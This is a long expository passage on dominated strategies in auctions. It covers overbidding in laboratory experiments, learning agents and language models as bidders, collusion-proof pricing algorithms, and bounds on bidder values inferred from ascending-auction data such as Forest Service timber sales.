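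An experimenter can therefore test the prediction by counting dominated bids, and can see how often the participant had a chance to notice her mistake by counting the dominated bids that lost money, here about one in eleven. Some mistakes are easier to notice than others. An overbid that wins at \$36 leaves her \$2 poorer. An underbid of \$31 that loses to a bid of \$32 costs her a gain of \$2 but leaves her balance unchanged, and an overbid that wins at \$20 looks like a success.

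### What people bid in second-price auctions

Kagel, Harstad and Levin found in 1987 that participants in sealed-bid second-price auctions tend to bid above their values, and many laboratories have since found the same. In Kagel and Levin's 1993 experiments, with groups of five or ten bidders, 67 per cent of bids were above the bidder's value, 27 per cent equal to it and 6 per cent below. Almost three quarters of the bids were therefore dominated.

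These errors were mostly modest. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, estimate that the average bid in such auctions differed from the bidder's value by about 5.6 per cent of the average value. They reconstructed this figure from published summaries because the individual bids were not available. They also estimate that about half the bids in an experiment by Li (2017) were truthful and about 40 per cent were overbids.

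Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) repeated Li's experiment with students in Berlin and found almost the same behaviour. Groups of four bid for prizes worth up to €130, and every auction counted towards their pay. In the first few rounds most participants bid too low, and the average losing bid was more than €10 away from the bidder's value. They then raised their bids too far. By the end of the ordinary auctions, about 40 per cent of sealed bids were more than €1 above the bidder's value, and overbids were three times as common as underbids.

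People with more auction experience make different mistakes. Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2011), in *Behavior in second-price auctions by highly experienced eBay buyers and sellers*, ran sealed-bid second-price auctions over the internet with people who had extensive eBay experience. These bidders still tended not to bid their values, but they were no more likely to overbid than to underbid. The overbids and underbids roughly cancelled out, so the seller's revenue was close to what truthful bids would have produced. However, the errors affected who won, and the auctions captured a substantially smaller share of the possible gains than earlier laboratory auctions had.

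Some experiments find little overbidding. According to *when a risky prospect is valued more than its best possible outcome*, a 2007 review by Lusk and Shogren found that several later studies with assigned values came closer to the theory. The paper adds that these studies looked at the values of all bidders, not only at the market price. The direction and size of the errors vary with the participants and the setting, but in every experiment described here, some participants did not bid exactly their value.

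### The same auction on a clock

An auctioneer can also run a second-price auction with an ascending clock. The price rises in small steps, and at each step every bidder decides whether to stay or leave for good. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the last rival left. If bidders cannot see when others leave, planning to leave at a given price is equivalent to submitting a sealed bid of that amount. The same plans are undominated in both auctions, so the theory predicts the same behaviour.

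People bid much closer to their values in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions. In the reconstruction by Shah and colleagues, the average error is 9.3 per cent of the average value with sealed bids, 5.8 per cent with a clock that hides when rivals leave, and 3.5 per cent with a clock that shows when they leave.

Li proposed *obvious dominance* as an explanation. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where the bidder could depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

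- **Sealed bids.** The worst result of bidding 0.8 is to gain nothing. The best result of bidding 0.9 is to win for free and gain 0.8. Bidding truthfully is therefore not obviously dominant, even though 0.9 never does better against the *same* rival bids.
- **A clock showing 0.5.** If she leaves now, she gains nothing. If she stays and plans to leave at 0.8, she also gains nothing at worst.
- **A clock showing 0.8.** If she leaves, she gains nothing. If she stays, the best she can hope for is to win at a price equal to her value, which also gains her nothing.

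To recognise ordinary dominance, a bidder has to compare two bids for each thing her rivals might do. Obvious dominance does not require this, as Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) explain in *Engineering Simplicity*. A bidder who lumps all the cases together can still see that she should stay in the auction until the price reaches her value.

The Berlin experiment tested whether this is really why the clock helps. A clock auction differs from a sealed-bid auction in several ways at once, so Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch added three intermediate versions and gave each version to between 64 and 72 participants. One route from plain sealed bids to the full clock has three steps:

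1. Participants submit sealed bids and then watch a clock play out the result. After the first three rounds, this step accounted for about half of the total reduction in errors.
2. Participants bid live on the clock but cannot see when rivals leave. This added 12 per cent of the total reduction, which was not statistically significant.
3. Participants also see when rivals leave. This contributed almost 40 per cent.

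Only the second step makes truthful bidding obviously dominant, but it had the smallest effect. The first step shows participants how their bids led to the result, without changing the rules or the available bids, and it largely prevented the habit of overbidding from developing.

Li's account fits the opening rounds better, where participants who bid live made far smaller errors. But this may be partly because people had seen ascending auctions before. After one or two rounds, participants who had watched the clock play out their sealed bids did as well as the live bidders had at the start. When the experimenters later added a random mark-up to make the rules unfamiliar, live bidders no longer had an advantage, even in the early rounds.

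Researchers do not agree on why seeing rivals leave has an effect. Participants in the open clock auction made errors about €1.55 smaller if, in the previous auction, a rival had left within €2 of their own value. This may be because watching a rival leave near her own value helps a bidder see what she would have gained or lost by leaving at a different price.

### Why people bid above their values

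Most explanations for aggressive bidding in first-price auctions do not apply to second-price auctions. A cautious person might bid more in a first-price auction to make sure of winning. In a second-price auction, bidding truthfully always earns her at least as much money as any other bid, so caution gives her no reason to bid differently. *An Externality-Robust Auction* identifies spite as one of the few motives that can explain overbidding there, because a losing bid may set the price the winner pays.

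Spite would change what the experiment measures, because the experimenter controls how much money a participant earns but not how she feels about it. If she enjoys seeing a rival pay more, or simply enjoys winning, bidding above her assigned value may not be dominated for her. For example, someone who would pay \$2 for the pleasure of winning should treat a \$34 prize as worth \$36, so a bid of \$36 is truthful.

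*Understanding overbidding in second price auctions* (Cooper and Fang) separated these motives by giving participants rough information about how much their rival valued the prize. Small and medium overbids were more common when bidders thought the rival's value was similar to their own, which fits a modified version of the joy of winning. Large overbids were more common when bidders thought the rival's value was much higher. This fits spite, because such a rival will probably win anyway, so an overbid is likely to raise the price the rival pays without making the overbidder win at a loss.

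*Spite vs. risk* (2019) found further evidence of spite in a different auction, where the losers also pay. Spite explained the bids better than risk aversion did, and a separate measure of participants' spite was consistent with how they bid. This is good evidence that some bidders are spiteful, but less direct evidence about bidding in the ordinary second-price auction.

The clock experiments are hard to reconcile with either enjoyment of winning or spite as the main explanation. A bidder who enjoys winning should stay on the clock past her value for the same reason she would submit a high sealed bid. Watching a clock after the bids are in should not reduce either motive.

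Misunderstanding explains these results more easily. *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions* (Georganas, Levin and McGee, 2016) describes bidders who understand that a higher bid can bring both gains and losses, but who may overestimate how much it raises their chance of winning or underestimate what it could cost. A participant who bids \$37 for a prize worth \$34 may think the higher bid improves her chance of getting a bargain. All of the extra wins are at prices above \$34, but she has to think through the cases to see this.

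People then keep making the mistake because they get little feedback: ten out of eleven such overbids do no harm. Several later experiments found less overbidding among people who had already lost money by overbidding or had experience of other auctions. Most plausibly, people overbid mainly because they misjudge the auction and seldom find out, while spite accounts for some of the largest overbids.

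### Learning agents and bids that stop mattering

Software agents now bid for many advertisers, and they too learn from what their bids have earned. A common method is *multiplicative weights*. The agent gives every possible bid a weight and picks each bid with a probability proportional to its weight. After each auction, it raises each bid's weight according to what that bid would have earned. Over time its *regret* per auction, meaning the average extra profit that the best single bid would have brought, shrinks towards zero.

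Such an agent learns to avoid a strictly dominated bid, which earns less than the bid that dominates it in every auction. A weakly dominated bid earns less only in some cases, and those cases may stop occurring. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, showed that this happens in repeated second-price auctions. In their example, one agent bids for a user with value 1 and the other for a user with value 0.5. The values stay the same in every auction, and neither agent may bid above its user's value. Suppose bids come in steps of 0.01.

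1. For the low agent, a bid of 0.5 weakly dominates every other bid, so its probability never falls. It starts at one in 51, or about 2 per cent.
2. The high agent therefore meets a bid of 0.5 at least about 2 per cent of the time. Against that bid, any bid below 0.5 loses and any bid above 0.5 gains 0.5. The high agent learns to bid above 0.5, and in the long run it bids lower only a limited number of times.
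3. From then on, the low agent loses whatever it bids. All its bids earn nothing, so their relative weights stop changing.

The low agent keeps bidding across the whole range from 0 to 0.5 indefinitely, with somewhat more weight on the higher bids that won a few early auctions. The high agent bids evenly between 0.5 and 1, because all those bids win at the same price. Almost all of both agents' bids are weakly dominated, but neither agent has anything left to learn from. The high agent pays about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5, so the seller loses nearly half the revenue that truthful bids would bring.

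Samuelson found this difficulty in repeated elimination. Kolumbus and Nisan call an outcome *co-undominated* if neither agent uses a bid that is weakly dominated against the bids its rival still uses. They prove that in any finite game, if two agents from a broad class of learning algorithms settle down, they settle on such an outcome. The class consists of algorithms that rarely choose an action whose average result has been clearly worse than another's. In the second-price auction, the user with the higher value then always wins, but the price can be low.

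The low price also gives users a reason to misreport their values to their own bidding agents. A user with value 0.4 who faces a rival with value 0.5 always loses if she enters her true value. If she enters 1, her agent always wins in the long run and pays about 0.27, for a gain of about 0.13 per auction. In a first-price auction, the same class of agents can settle only where the higher-value user wins and pays close to the other's value, so users have no lasting reason to misreport.

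This result depends on bidders' values staying fixed, so real advertising auctions may behave differently. In *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020), each bidder draws a new value for every auction, and agents in second-price auctions do learn to bid truthfully. When rivals' bids vary between auctions, an agent keeps encountering cases where a dominated bid costs it money. Kolumbus and Nisan also expect revenue to fall less when many advertisers with varying values take part, but they doubt the loss would be negligible.

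*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows how much depends on whether dominance is strict. Suppose the strongest bidder promises to pay her rivals a large sum whenever she bids anything other than her value. Truthful bidding is then strictly dominant for her, because any other bid loses her money, and her agent learns to bid only her value. The rivals' agents bid zero in return for a tiny payment, so she gets the good for almost nothing and the seller earns even less than before.

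### Agents that avoid dominated prices

Strict dominance supports much firmer predictions. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) applies it to sellers who set prices by algorithm. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that two sellers using *Q-learning*, a method that values actions partly by their future consequences, usually learn to charge more than the competitive price. The sellers typically captured about 70 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopoly. Fish and colleagues later found similar collusion among commercial language models.

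In the market model, two sellers offer products of equal quality $a$. If they charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first seller's share of customers is

$$\frac{e^{\mu(a-p_1)}}{e^{\mu(a-p_1)} + e^{\mu(a-p_2)} + e^{\mu a_0}},$$

where $\mu$ measures how sensitive customers are to price and $a_0$ is the appeal of buying nothing. A seller who cuts her price gains some customers from her rival but not all of them. With the values that Nisan and Zerah used in their simulations, each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive equilibrium price is then about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.

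Nisan and Zerah call an action *empirically dominated* if some other single action would have earned strictly more in nearly every round so far. A *domination-avoiding* agent learns to almost never play such actions. This broad class includes agents that use multiplicative weights or many other standard methods, even if they also take account of recent prices.

They prove that such agents, playing each other in any finite game, eventually almost never use a strategy that repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies would remove. Once the agents abandon the first of these strategies, any strategy that made sense only against them starts to lose in nearly every round, and the agents abandon it too.

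As a simplified example, suppose that costs are zero, $\mu = 1$, and customers must buy from one of the two sellers. The competitive price is then 2. Suppose also that prices can go up to 5 in very small steps.

- If the rival charges 5, the best reply is about 3.93. If the rival charges less, cutting the price from 5 to 3.93 raises profit by an even larger proportion. So 3.93 strictly dominates every higher price.
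- Once neither seller charges more than 3.93, the same argument lowers the cap to about 3.16, then to 2.66, then to 2.36, and so on towards 2.
- From below, a price of about 1.28 dominates everything cheaper, because it earns more even if the rival gives the product away. The next round raises this floor to about 1.67.

In general, if neighbouring prices are at most $\epsilon$ apart, every price more than $2\epsilon$ from the competitive one disappears. Sellers who avoid domination therefore end up charging competitive prices almost all the time.

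Low regret alone does not guarantee this. In the simplified market, suppose both sellers charge 5 in 95 per cent of rounds and 95 in the rest. Each earns 4.75 per round, compared with 1 at the competitive price. The best single price against this pattern is about 90.5, which earns about 4.5, so neither seller has any regret. Two algorithms could follow this pattern on a fixed schedule and return to ordinary learning if the other departed from it. But a price of 90.5 beats 95 in every round, so a domination-avoiding agent would soon stop charging 95 and the pattern would collapse.

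The theorem does not apply to Q-learning agents because they take future results into account. Such an agent can learn that a price cut raises its profit now but starts a period of low prices, and it may then keep its price high. A domination-avoiding agent never accepts a worse result now for a better one later. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result, since a sufficiently clever agent would not avoid dominated prices in their sense.

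The theorem also does not rule out any bid in the second-price auction, where no bid is strictly dominated, so it is consistent with the low prices that Kolumbus and Nisan found.

### Language models as bidders

Language models can read the rules of an auction and bid without any training in bidding. Shah and colleagues gave five models the same kind of task that laboratory participants get. Three copies of a model bid against each other, each with its own value between \$0 and \$49. The researchers told each copy to maximise its expected profit from a single auction and to write a short plan before bidding. The table shows the results for sealed-bid second-price auctions. The last column leaves out bids within 2 per cent of the bidder's value.

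| Bidder | Number of bids | Average error, as a share of the average value | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, reconstructed from Kagel and Levin | – | 5.6% | About 92% too high |
| GPT-4o | 270 | 8.7% | 81% too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 9.7% | About two thirds too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 3.0% | All too low |
| Llama-3-8B | 90 | 54.9% | 94% too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 87 | 0.2% | Only one error |

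GPT-4o placed 31 per cent of its bids within 2 per cent of its value, so at least 69 per cent were dominated. This is close to the human rate, but most of GPT-4o's errors were bids below its value, whereas people mostly bid above theirs. A seller who used GPT-4o to forecast revenue from human bidders would therefore underestimate that revenue. GPT-5-mini, the only model in the group that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly.

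The models also did better in clock auctions. In auctions where the bidders' values were related, GPT-4o's average error fell from 10.7 per cent with sealed bids to 0.8 per cent on an open clock. Zhu and colleagues found similar improvements on a clock that hides when rivals leave. Gemma 3 27B bid \$5.30 below its value on average in sealed auctions and only \$0.30 below on the clock. No model in their clock auctions stayed in after the price had risen much above its value.

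The written plans suggest why the older models fail. The most common plan in the sealed second-price auction was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o bid about 82 per cent of its value in first-price auctions and 88 per cent in second-price auctions. Such bids are undominated in the first-price auction but dominated in the second-price auction, so the model passes one test and fails the other with nearly the same behaviour. In one case it bid \$33.90 with a value of \$34, which would have cost it nothing against truthful rivals because values were whole dollars.

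Zhu and colleagues then added various texts to the rules and measured the average distance between bids and values. They pooled the results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B.

| Text added to the rules | Average error without it | Average error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Your bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | \$3.20 | \$1.95 |
| A description of what happens if you win and if you lose | \$3.20 | \$1.29 |
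| Identify and eliminate dominated bids | \$3.24 | \$2.88 |
| Consider what the other players will bid | \$3.16 | \$3.93 |
| All bidders are rational, and everyone knows it | \$3.16 | \$2.13 |
| Act as a risk-averse bidder | \$3.20 | \$4.71 |

Asking the models to eliminate dominated bids had no detectable effect on their bidding, though the share of plans that mentioned dominance rose from zero to about 20 per cent. The first two additions worked much better, although none of the 600 plans written after the first one repeated its point. The evidence for these two is only moderately strong, because their effects narrowly miss statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level after a correction for all twenty texts the researchers tried.

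The models bid worse when they were encouraged to think about their rivals or told to be cautious. Neither consideration should affect the bid in a second-price auction. These prompts seem to have given the models more reasons to shade their bids.

Newer models rarely make these mistakes under the standard rules. Bids by GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their values by an average of 3 cents, and the models often proved in their plans that truthful bidding is dominant. But some models' bids depended on the wording. When Zhu and colleagues described the same payment as a "price to win" set by the highest rival bid, Claude Sonnet 5's bids went from matching its values exactly to differing from them by \$8.70 on average. In many of its plans, it mistook the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the equilibrium for that format. GPT-5 and GPT-5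 mini bid their values under either description.

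## Inferring values from observed bids

Outside the laboratory, an analyst can't observe what a good is worth to a bidder but can often observe her bids. The prediction gives a set of possible bids for each value, so the analyst can use it to find the set of values that could have produced each observed bid.

In the almost truthful auction with two bidders, $\alpha = 0.001$ and a lottery run 10 per cent of the time, a surviving bid is at most 0.036 below the bidder's value and never above it. A bid of 0.75 therefore implies a value between 0.75 and 0.786. In fact, no bid more than 0.018 below the value survives, so an analyst who works out the exact set of surviving bids can narrow the range to between 0.75 and 0.768. In a second-price auction, a bid of 0.75 implies a value of exactly 0.75, and in a first-price auction it implies only that the value is above 0.75. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's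 second round of elimination would raise that lower bound, but it requires the distribution of values, which is usually what the analyst is trying to find.

### Two assumptions about ascending auctions

The best-known method of this kind is for the open ascending auction, also called the English auction. The standard model is a clock auction like the one in the previous section, in which each loser leaves when the price reaches her value, so her last bid reveals that value. At a real auction, people call out bids when they like and often raise the price in jumps. Some never bid, because the price passes their value while others are bidding.

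Haile and Tamer (2003), in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, replaced the clock with two assumptions:

1. Nobody bids above her own value.
2. No loser lets the auction end while she could still outbid the winner at a profit.

Both follow from avoiding dominated strategies if bidding is free and everyone has time to respond. Suppose a bidder plans to bid above her value at some point. From then on she can win only at a loss, so at best she earns nothing. If she stays silent from that point instead, she never loses money, whatever her rivals do.

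For the second assumption, suppose a bidder values the good at 100, a rival has bid 85, the minimum increment is 5, and the auctioneer is about to bring down the hammer. If the bidder stays silent, she earns 0. If she bids 90, she earns 10 if nobody outbids her and loses nothing if somebody does. Staying silent is therefore dominated.

This argument works only at the last call. Earlier in the auction, almost any pattern of bids below her value can be part of an undominated strategy, because rivals may react to what she does. A rival might plan to give up if she jumps to 60 but keep bidding up to 90 if she goes up in steps. The two assumptions therefore don't restrict when she bids or how far she jumps.

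Haile and Tamer describe two settings where the second assumption can fail even though no one plays a dominated strategy. In an online auction with a fixed closing time, a rival can bid at the last second, leaving others no time to respond. If each bid costs something, a bidder who infers from a rival's early bids that she will probably lose may sensibly stop bidding before the price reaches her value.

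The assumptions also allow some dominated behaviour. In a clock auction, a bidder with value 80 who leaves at 60 because two rivals seem certain to outbid her is playing a dominated strategy. But she violates neither assumption if the final price is above 80.

### From three bids to a distribution of values

Suppose three people take part in an auction with an increment of 5, and their highest bids are 60, 80 and 85. Each loser's value is at least her own bid and at most 90, because otherwise she would have bid 90 to beat the winning bid of 85. So the value of the person who bid 60 is between 60 and 90, and the value of the person who bid 80 is between 80 and 90. The winner's value is at least 85 and has no upper limit.

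The second-highest value lies between 80 and 90. Two people bid at least 80, so at least two values are 80 or more, and neither loser's value exceeds 90. We cannot tell from the bids who has the second-highest value, since the person who stopped at 60 may value the good at 89.

With records of many auctions, the analyst can turn such limits into limits on the whole distribution. Let $F(v)$ be the proportion of bidders whose value is at most $v$. If three bidders' values are independent draws from this distribution, the second-highest is at most $v$ with probability

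$$3F(v)^2 - 2F(v)^3.$$

Suppose the winning bid plus the increment is 90 or less in half of all three-bidder auctions. The second-highest value is then 90 or less in at least half of auctions, so $F(90) \ge 0.5$. Suppose also that the second-highest bid is 90 or less in 60 per cent of auctions. A value is never below the bid of the same rank, so the second-highest value is 90 or less in no more than 60 per cent of auctions, and $F(90) \le 0.567$. Between 50 and 57 per cent of bidders therefore value the good at 90 or less.

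Bids of other ranks and auctions with other numbers of bidders give further limits, and Haile and Tamer use the tightest at each value. If people bid as they would in a clock auction and there is no minimum increment, the top two bids are equal and the upper and lower limits coincide. An analyst with enough data then loses nothing by starting from the weaker assumptions.

### Bounds on the reserve price

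A seller usually wants to know the distribution so that she can choose a reserve price. Under standard conditions, the best reserve is the price $p$ that maximizes the profit $(p - v_0)(1 - F(p))$, where $v_0$ is what the good is worth to the seller. This is the price she would quote to a single buyer, so it does not depend on the number of bidders. Limits on $F$ give limits on this profit. The table continues the example with $v_0 = 0$ and assumed figures for the other prices.

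| Price | Share of bidders who would pay it | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% to 86% | 40.0 to 43.0 |
| 70 | 66% to 72% | 46.2 to 50.4 |
| 80 | 56% to 62% | 44.8 to 49.6 |
| 90 | 43% to 50% | 39.0 to 45.0 |

A price of 70 earns at least 46.2. Prices of 50 and 90 always earn less than that, so neither is best. Either 70 or 80 could be the best price.

This step needs more than the two assumptions about bidding. Haile and Tamer also assume that profit has a single peak and that the bidders play some equilibrium, though the analyst need not know which one.

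### Timber auctions in Washington and Oregon

Haile and Tamer applied the method to timber-harvesting contracts that the US Forest Service auctioned between 1982 and 1990. Each auction had an average of 5.7 bidders, mostly sawmills, wood-product companies and loggers. They bid in the same room, so they could respond to each other's bids. Officials reported that jump bids were common. The median winning bid was \$55,623 and the median gap between the top two bids was \$309, many times the minimum increment but a tiny share of the price.

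Because the gaps were small, the limits on the distribution of values lie close together. The estimated effects of a tract's characteristics are also fairly precise. For example, an extra dollar of estimated manufacturing cost lowers a typical bidder's value by 81 to 85 cents, and an extra dollar of selling price for the finished products raises it by 61 to 71 cents.

The limits on the best reserve price are much wider. The table gives them for several possible costs to the Forest Service, in 1983 dollars per thousand board feet of timber. The last two columns show what would happen if the agency set the reserve halfway between the limits.

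| Cost of selling | Best reserve price | Change in profit | Chance of no bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62 to 110 | −2.74 to +6.67 | 7% to 12% |
| 60 | 86 to 121 | +3.14 to +12.04 | 15% to 28% |
| 80 | 98 to 126 | +6.82 to +15.03 | 28% to 46% |
| 120 | 145 to 167 | +31.64 to +33.72 | 84% to 89% |

Profit changes slowly near its peak, so even slight uncertainty about the distribution of values means that many reserve prices could be the most profitable one. Even so, the actual reserve of about \$54 was below the lower limit of that range at every cost considered. Raising the reserve to increase profit would have left more timber unsold, however, and the Forest Service aimed to sell at least 85 per cent of the volume it offered.

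### What an equilibrium assumption adds

An analyst who trusts the clock model can estimate single numbers instead of ranges. The two common ways to do this have very different data requirements.

One approach treats every losing bid as the loser's exact value. *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) does this for an online auction, on the grounds that bidding up to one's value is weakly dominant. In the three-bid example, the losers' values would be exactly 60 and 80. But when prices can jump, a bidder whose value is 75 may stop at 60 because the next bid she heard was above 75.

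The other way uses only the price and assumes it equals the second-highest value. Zincenko (2026) uses this assumption in *Counterfactual Revenues in Ascending Auctions* to estimate a seller's expected revenue at every possible reserve price. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of auctions, and the method allows for several equally good reserve prices. In the example, Zincenko would put the second-highest value at 85, inside Haile and Tamer's range of 80 to 90.

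Haile and Tamer tested both approaches on artificial auctions with six bidders, where they knew the true distribution. With increments of 5 per cent, treating losing bids as values left the true distribution outside the 90 per cent confidence bands over most of its range, even when nobody made jump bids. Using only the price worked much better, but it also gave poor results when bidders made jump bids a quarter of the time. More data would not fix either problem, because the estimate converges to the wrong distribution.

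The bounds are safer but less precise. In one of these experiments the best reserve price was 42.1, and the estimated lower and upper limits averaged 28.4 and 67.7. For a seller whose auctions have tiny increments and few jumps, it seems reasonable to accept Zincenko's assumption to get a usable answer. Treating all losing bids as values is much harder to defend.

### Tighter bounds and weaker assumptions

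Haile and Tamer left open whether their upper and lower limits use all the information in the bids. Chesher and Rosen (2015) showed in *Identification of the distribution of valuations in an incomplete model* that these limits do not. The tightest bounds also restrict how the distribution rises between the two limits.

In the example, whenever the top two bids are 85 and 80, the second-highest value lies between 80 and 90. If this happens in 10 per cent of three-bidder auctions, $3F^2 - 2F^3$ must rise by at least 0.1 between 80 and 90. A distribution that is flat there is impossible, even if it respects the limits at every single value. There are infinitely many such conditions, so applied researchers often use only the simpler limits.

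Other papers drop the assumption that values are independent. Two sawmills may both value a tract highly because of something the analyst cannot see. Chesher and Rosen (2017), in *Incomplete English Auction Models with Heterogeneity*, extend the same two behavioural assumptions to such cases. Aradillas‐López, Gandhi and Quint (2013), in *Identification and Inference in Ascending Auctions With Correlated Private Values*, assume instead that the price equals the second-highest value, and find that values in Forest Service auctions are correlated. The winner's value is then usually closer to the runner-up's than independence would suggest, so the seller has less to gain from a reserve price. They conclude that the most profitable reserve is substantially lower than the usual analysis implies. This weakens the case that the Forest Service's reserves were far too low, but does not show that those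 reserves were right.

Differences between bidders can tighten the bounds when the data show who made each bid (Coey, Larsen and colleagues, 2017, *Ascending auctions with bidder asymmetries*).

### When bidders can wait for the next auction

The second assumption fails if a similar good will be auctioned soon. A dealer may let a rival have a car at a price she could beat because she hopes to get the next one for less. Kim, Kim and Pal (2026), in *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions*, therefore assume only that a loser expects to gain at least as much from later auctions as from winning now.

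Suppose a rival wins a car at 50, the next car is worth 60 per cent as much to every dealer, and bid increments are negligible. If the first car is worth $v$ to a losing dealer, she gave up a profit of $v - 50$. By waiting, she could gain at most $0.6v$, if she got the next car for free. So $v - 50 \le 0.6v$, and her value is at most 125. Under Haile and Tamer's rule, the limit would be 50. If bidding for the next car starts at 20, she can gain at most $0.6v - 20$ by waiting, and the limit falls from 125 to 75.

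Kim and colleagues applied this to 43,165 sales at a Korean wholesale auction of used cars in 2001 and 2002. Their upper and lower limits on the proportion of dealers with values below a given level were on average 3 to 11 percentage points apart, depending on the type of car. For 10,811 auctions on the American website Cars and Bids in 2024 and 2025, the gap was 12 to 18 points. New listings appear on the site all the time, so a losing bidder can always wait and the original rule never applies.

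In the American data, a second upper limit, based on each person's highest bid across several auctions, also fell below the lower limit at some values, and no distribution can satisfy both. Kim and colleagues suspect that about half of the bidders were casual visitors who never seriously competed. Counting only serious bidders removed nearly all of the conflict but widened the bounds to between 15 and 29 points.

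Many data sets do not record the number of bidders. In *Identification in ascending auctions, with an application to digital rights management*, Freyberger and Larsen find conditions under which the reserve price and two bids from each auction are enough to recover the distributions of both the number of bidders and their values. They apply the method to sales of used iPhones.

### What breaks the bounds

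As the Cars and Bids case shows, limits that cross are a sign that some assumption is false. *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026) gives the general rule that the analyst should reject the model if no distribution fits the data. But a distribution can fit the data even when an assumption is false.

**Dominated bids.** If the person who bid 80 in the example values the good at only 75, her true value is outside the calculated range. Laboratory bidders often bid above their values in sealed-bid auctions but make smaller errors in clock auctions, so the method's focus on ascending auctions reduces this problem somewhat.

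**Collusion.** Suppose the same three bidders agree to stop at 30 and share the profit later. The method then puts both losers' values at 35 or less, although their true values may be close to 90. If a ring halves every bid and the increment is negligible, the bids look the same as those of honest bidders with half the values, so no test on the bids alone can detect the ring. Haile and Tamer assume that their timber bidders competed.

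A bidder's value may depend on what other bidders know. For example, a company bidding for an oil field may raise its estimate when it sees a rival stay in. Its willingness to pay then changes during the auction, so its last bid no longer bounds a single fixed value. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) partly addresses this problem. It assumes that bidders play an equilibrium but assumes very little about what they know, and it still obtains bounds for goods that have the same unknown value to everyone.

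Bidders who are unsure of their own values cause a milder problem. If such a bidder's value may be up to 10 per cent above or below the centre of the range she considers possible, a bid of 80 shows only that the top of that range is at least 80, so her true value might be as low as about 65.5.

### Rankings of schools

The same reasoning applies to choices without prices. Many cities assign pupils to schools by *deferred acceptance*, which uses pupils' ranked lists and the schools' priorities. If lists can be any length, ranking all schools truthfully is never worse for a pupil than submitting any other list. But a pupil with low grades loses nothing by leaving out a school that is certain to reject her, so a school missing from her list may still be her favourite.

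Fack, Grenet and He (2019), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, use the fact that a pupil who avoids dominated strategies ranks the schools she lists in her true order of preference. Suppose 40 per cent of pupils list school B above school C, 10 per cent list C above B, and the rest leave out at least one of them. Then between 40 and 90 per cent of pupils prefer B to C.

Fack and colleagues studied 1,590 pupils applying to 11 high schools in southern Paris, where each pupil could list at most eight. Their tests rejected the assumption that pupils listed their favourite schools truthfully and left out only those they liked less. They also tested the weaker assumption that each pupil got her favourite among the schools that would have admitted her, by comparing it with the limits from undominated strategies, and did not reject it. These results depend on their model of preferences, but estimates based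 on the weaker assumption also predicted admissions better than estimates that assumed the lists were truthful.
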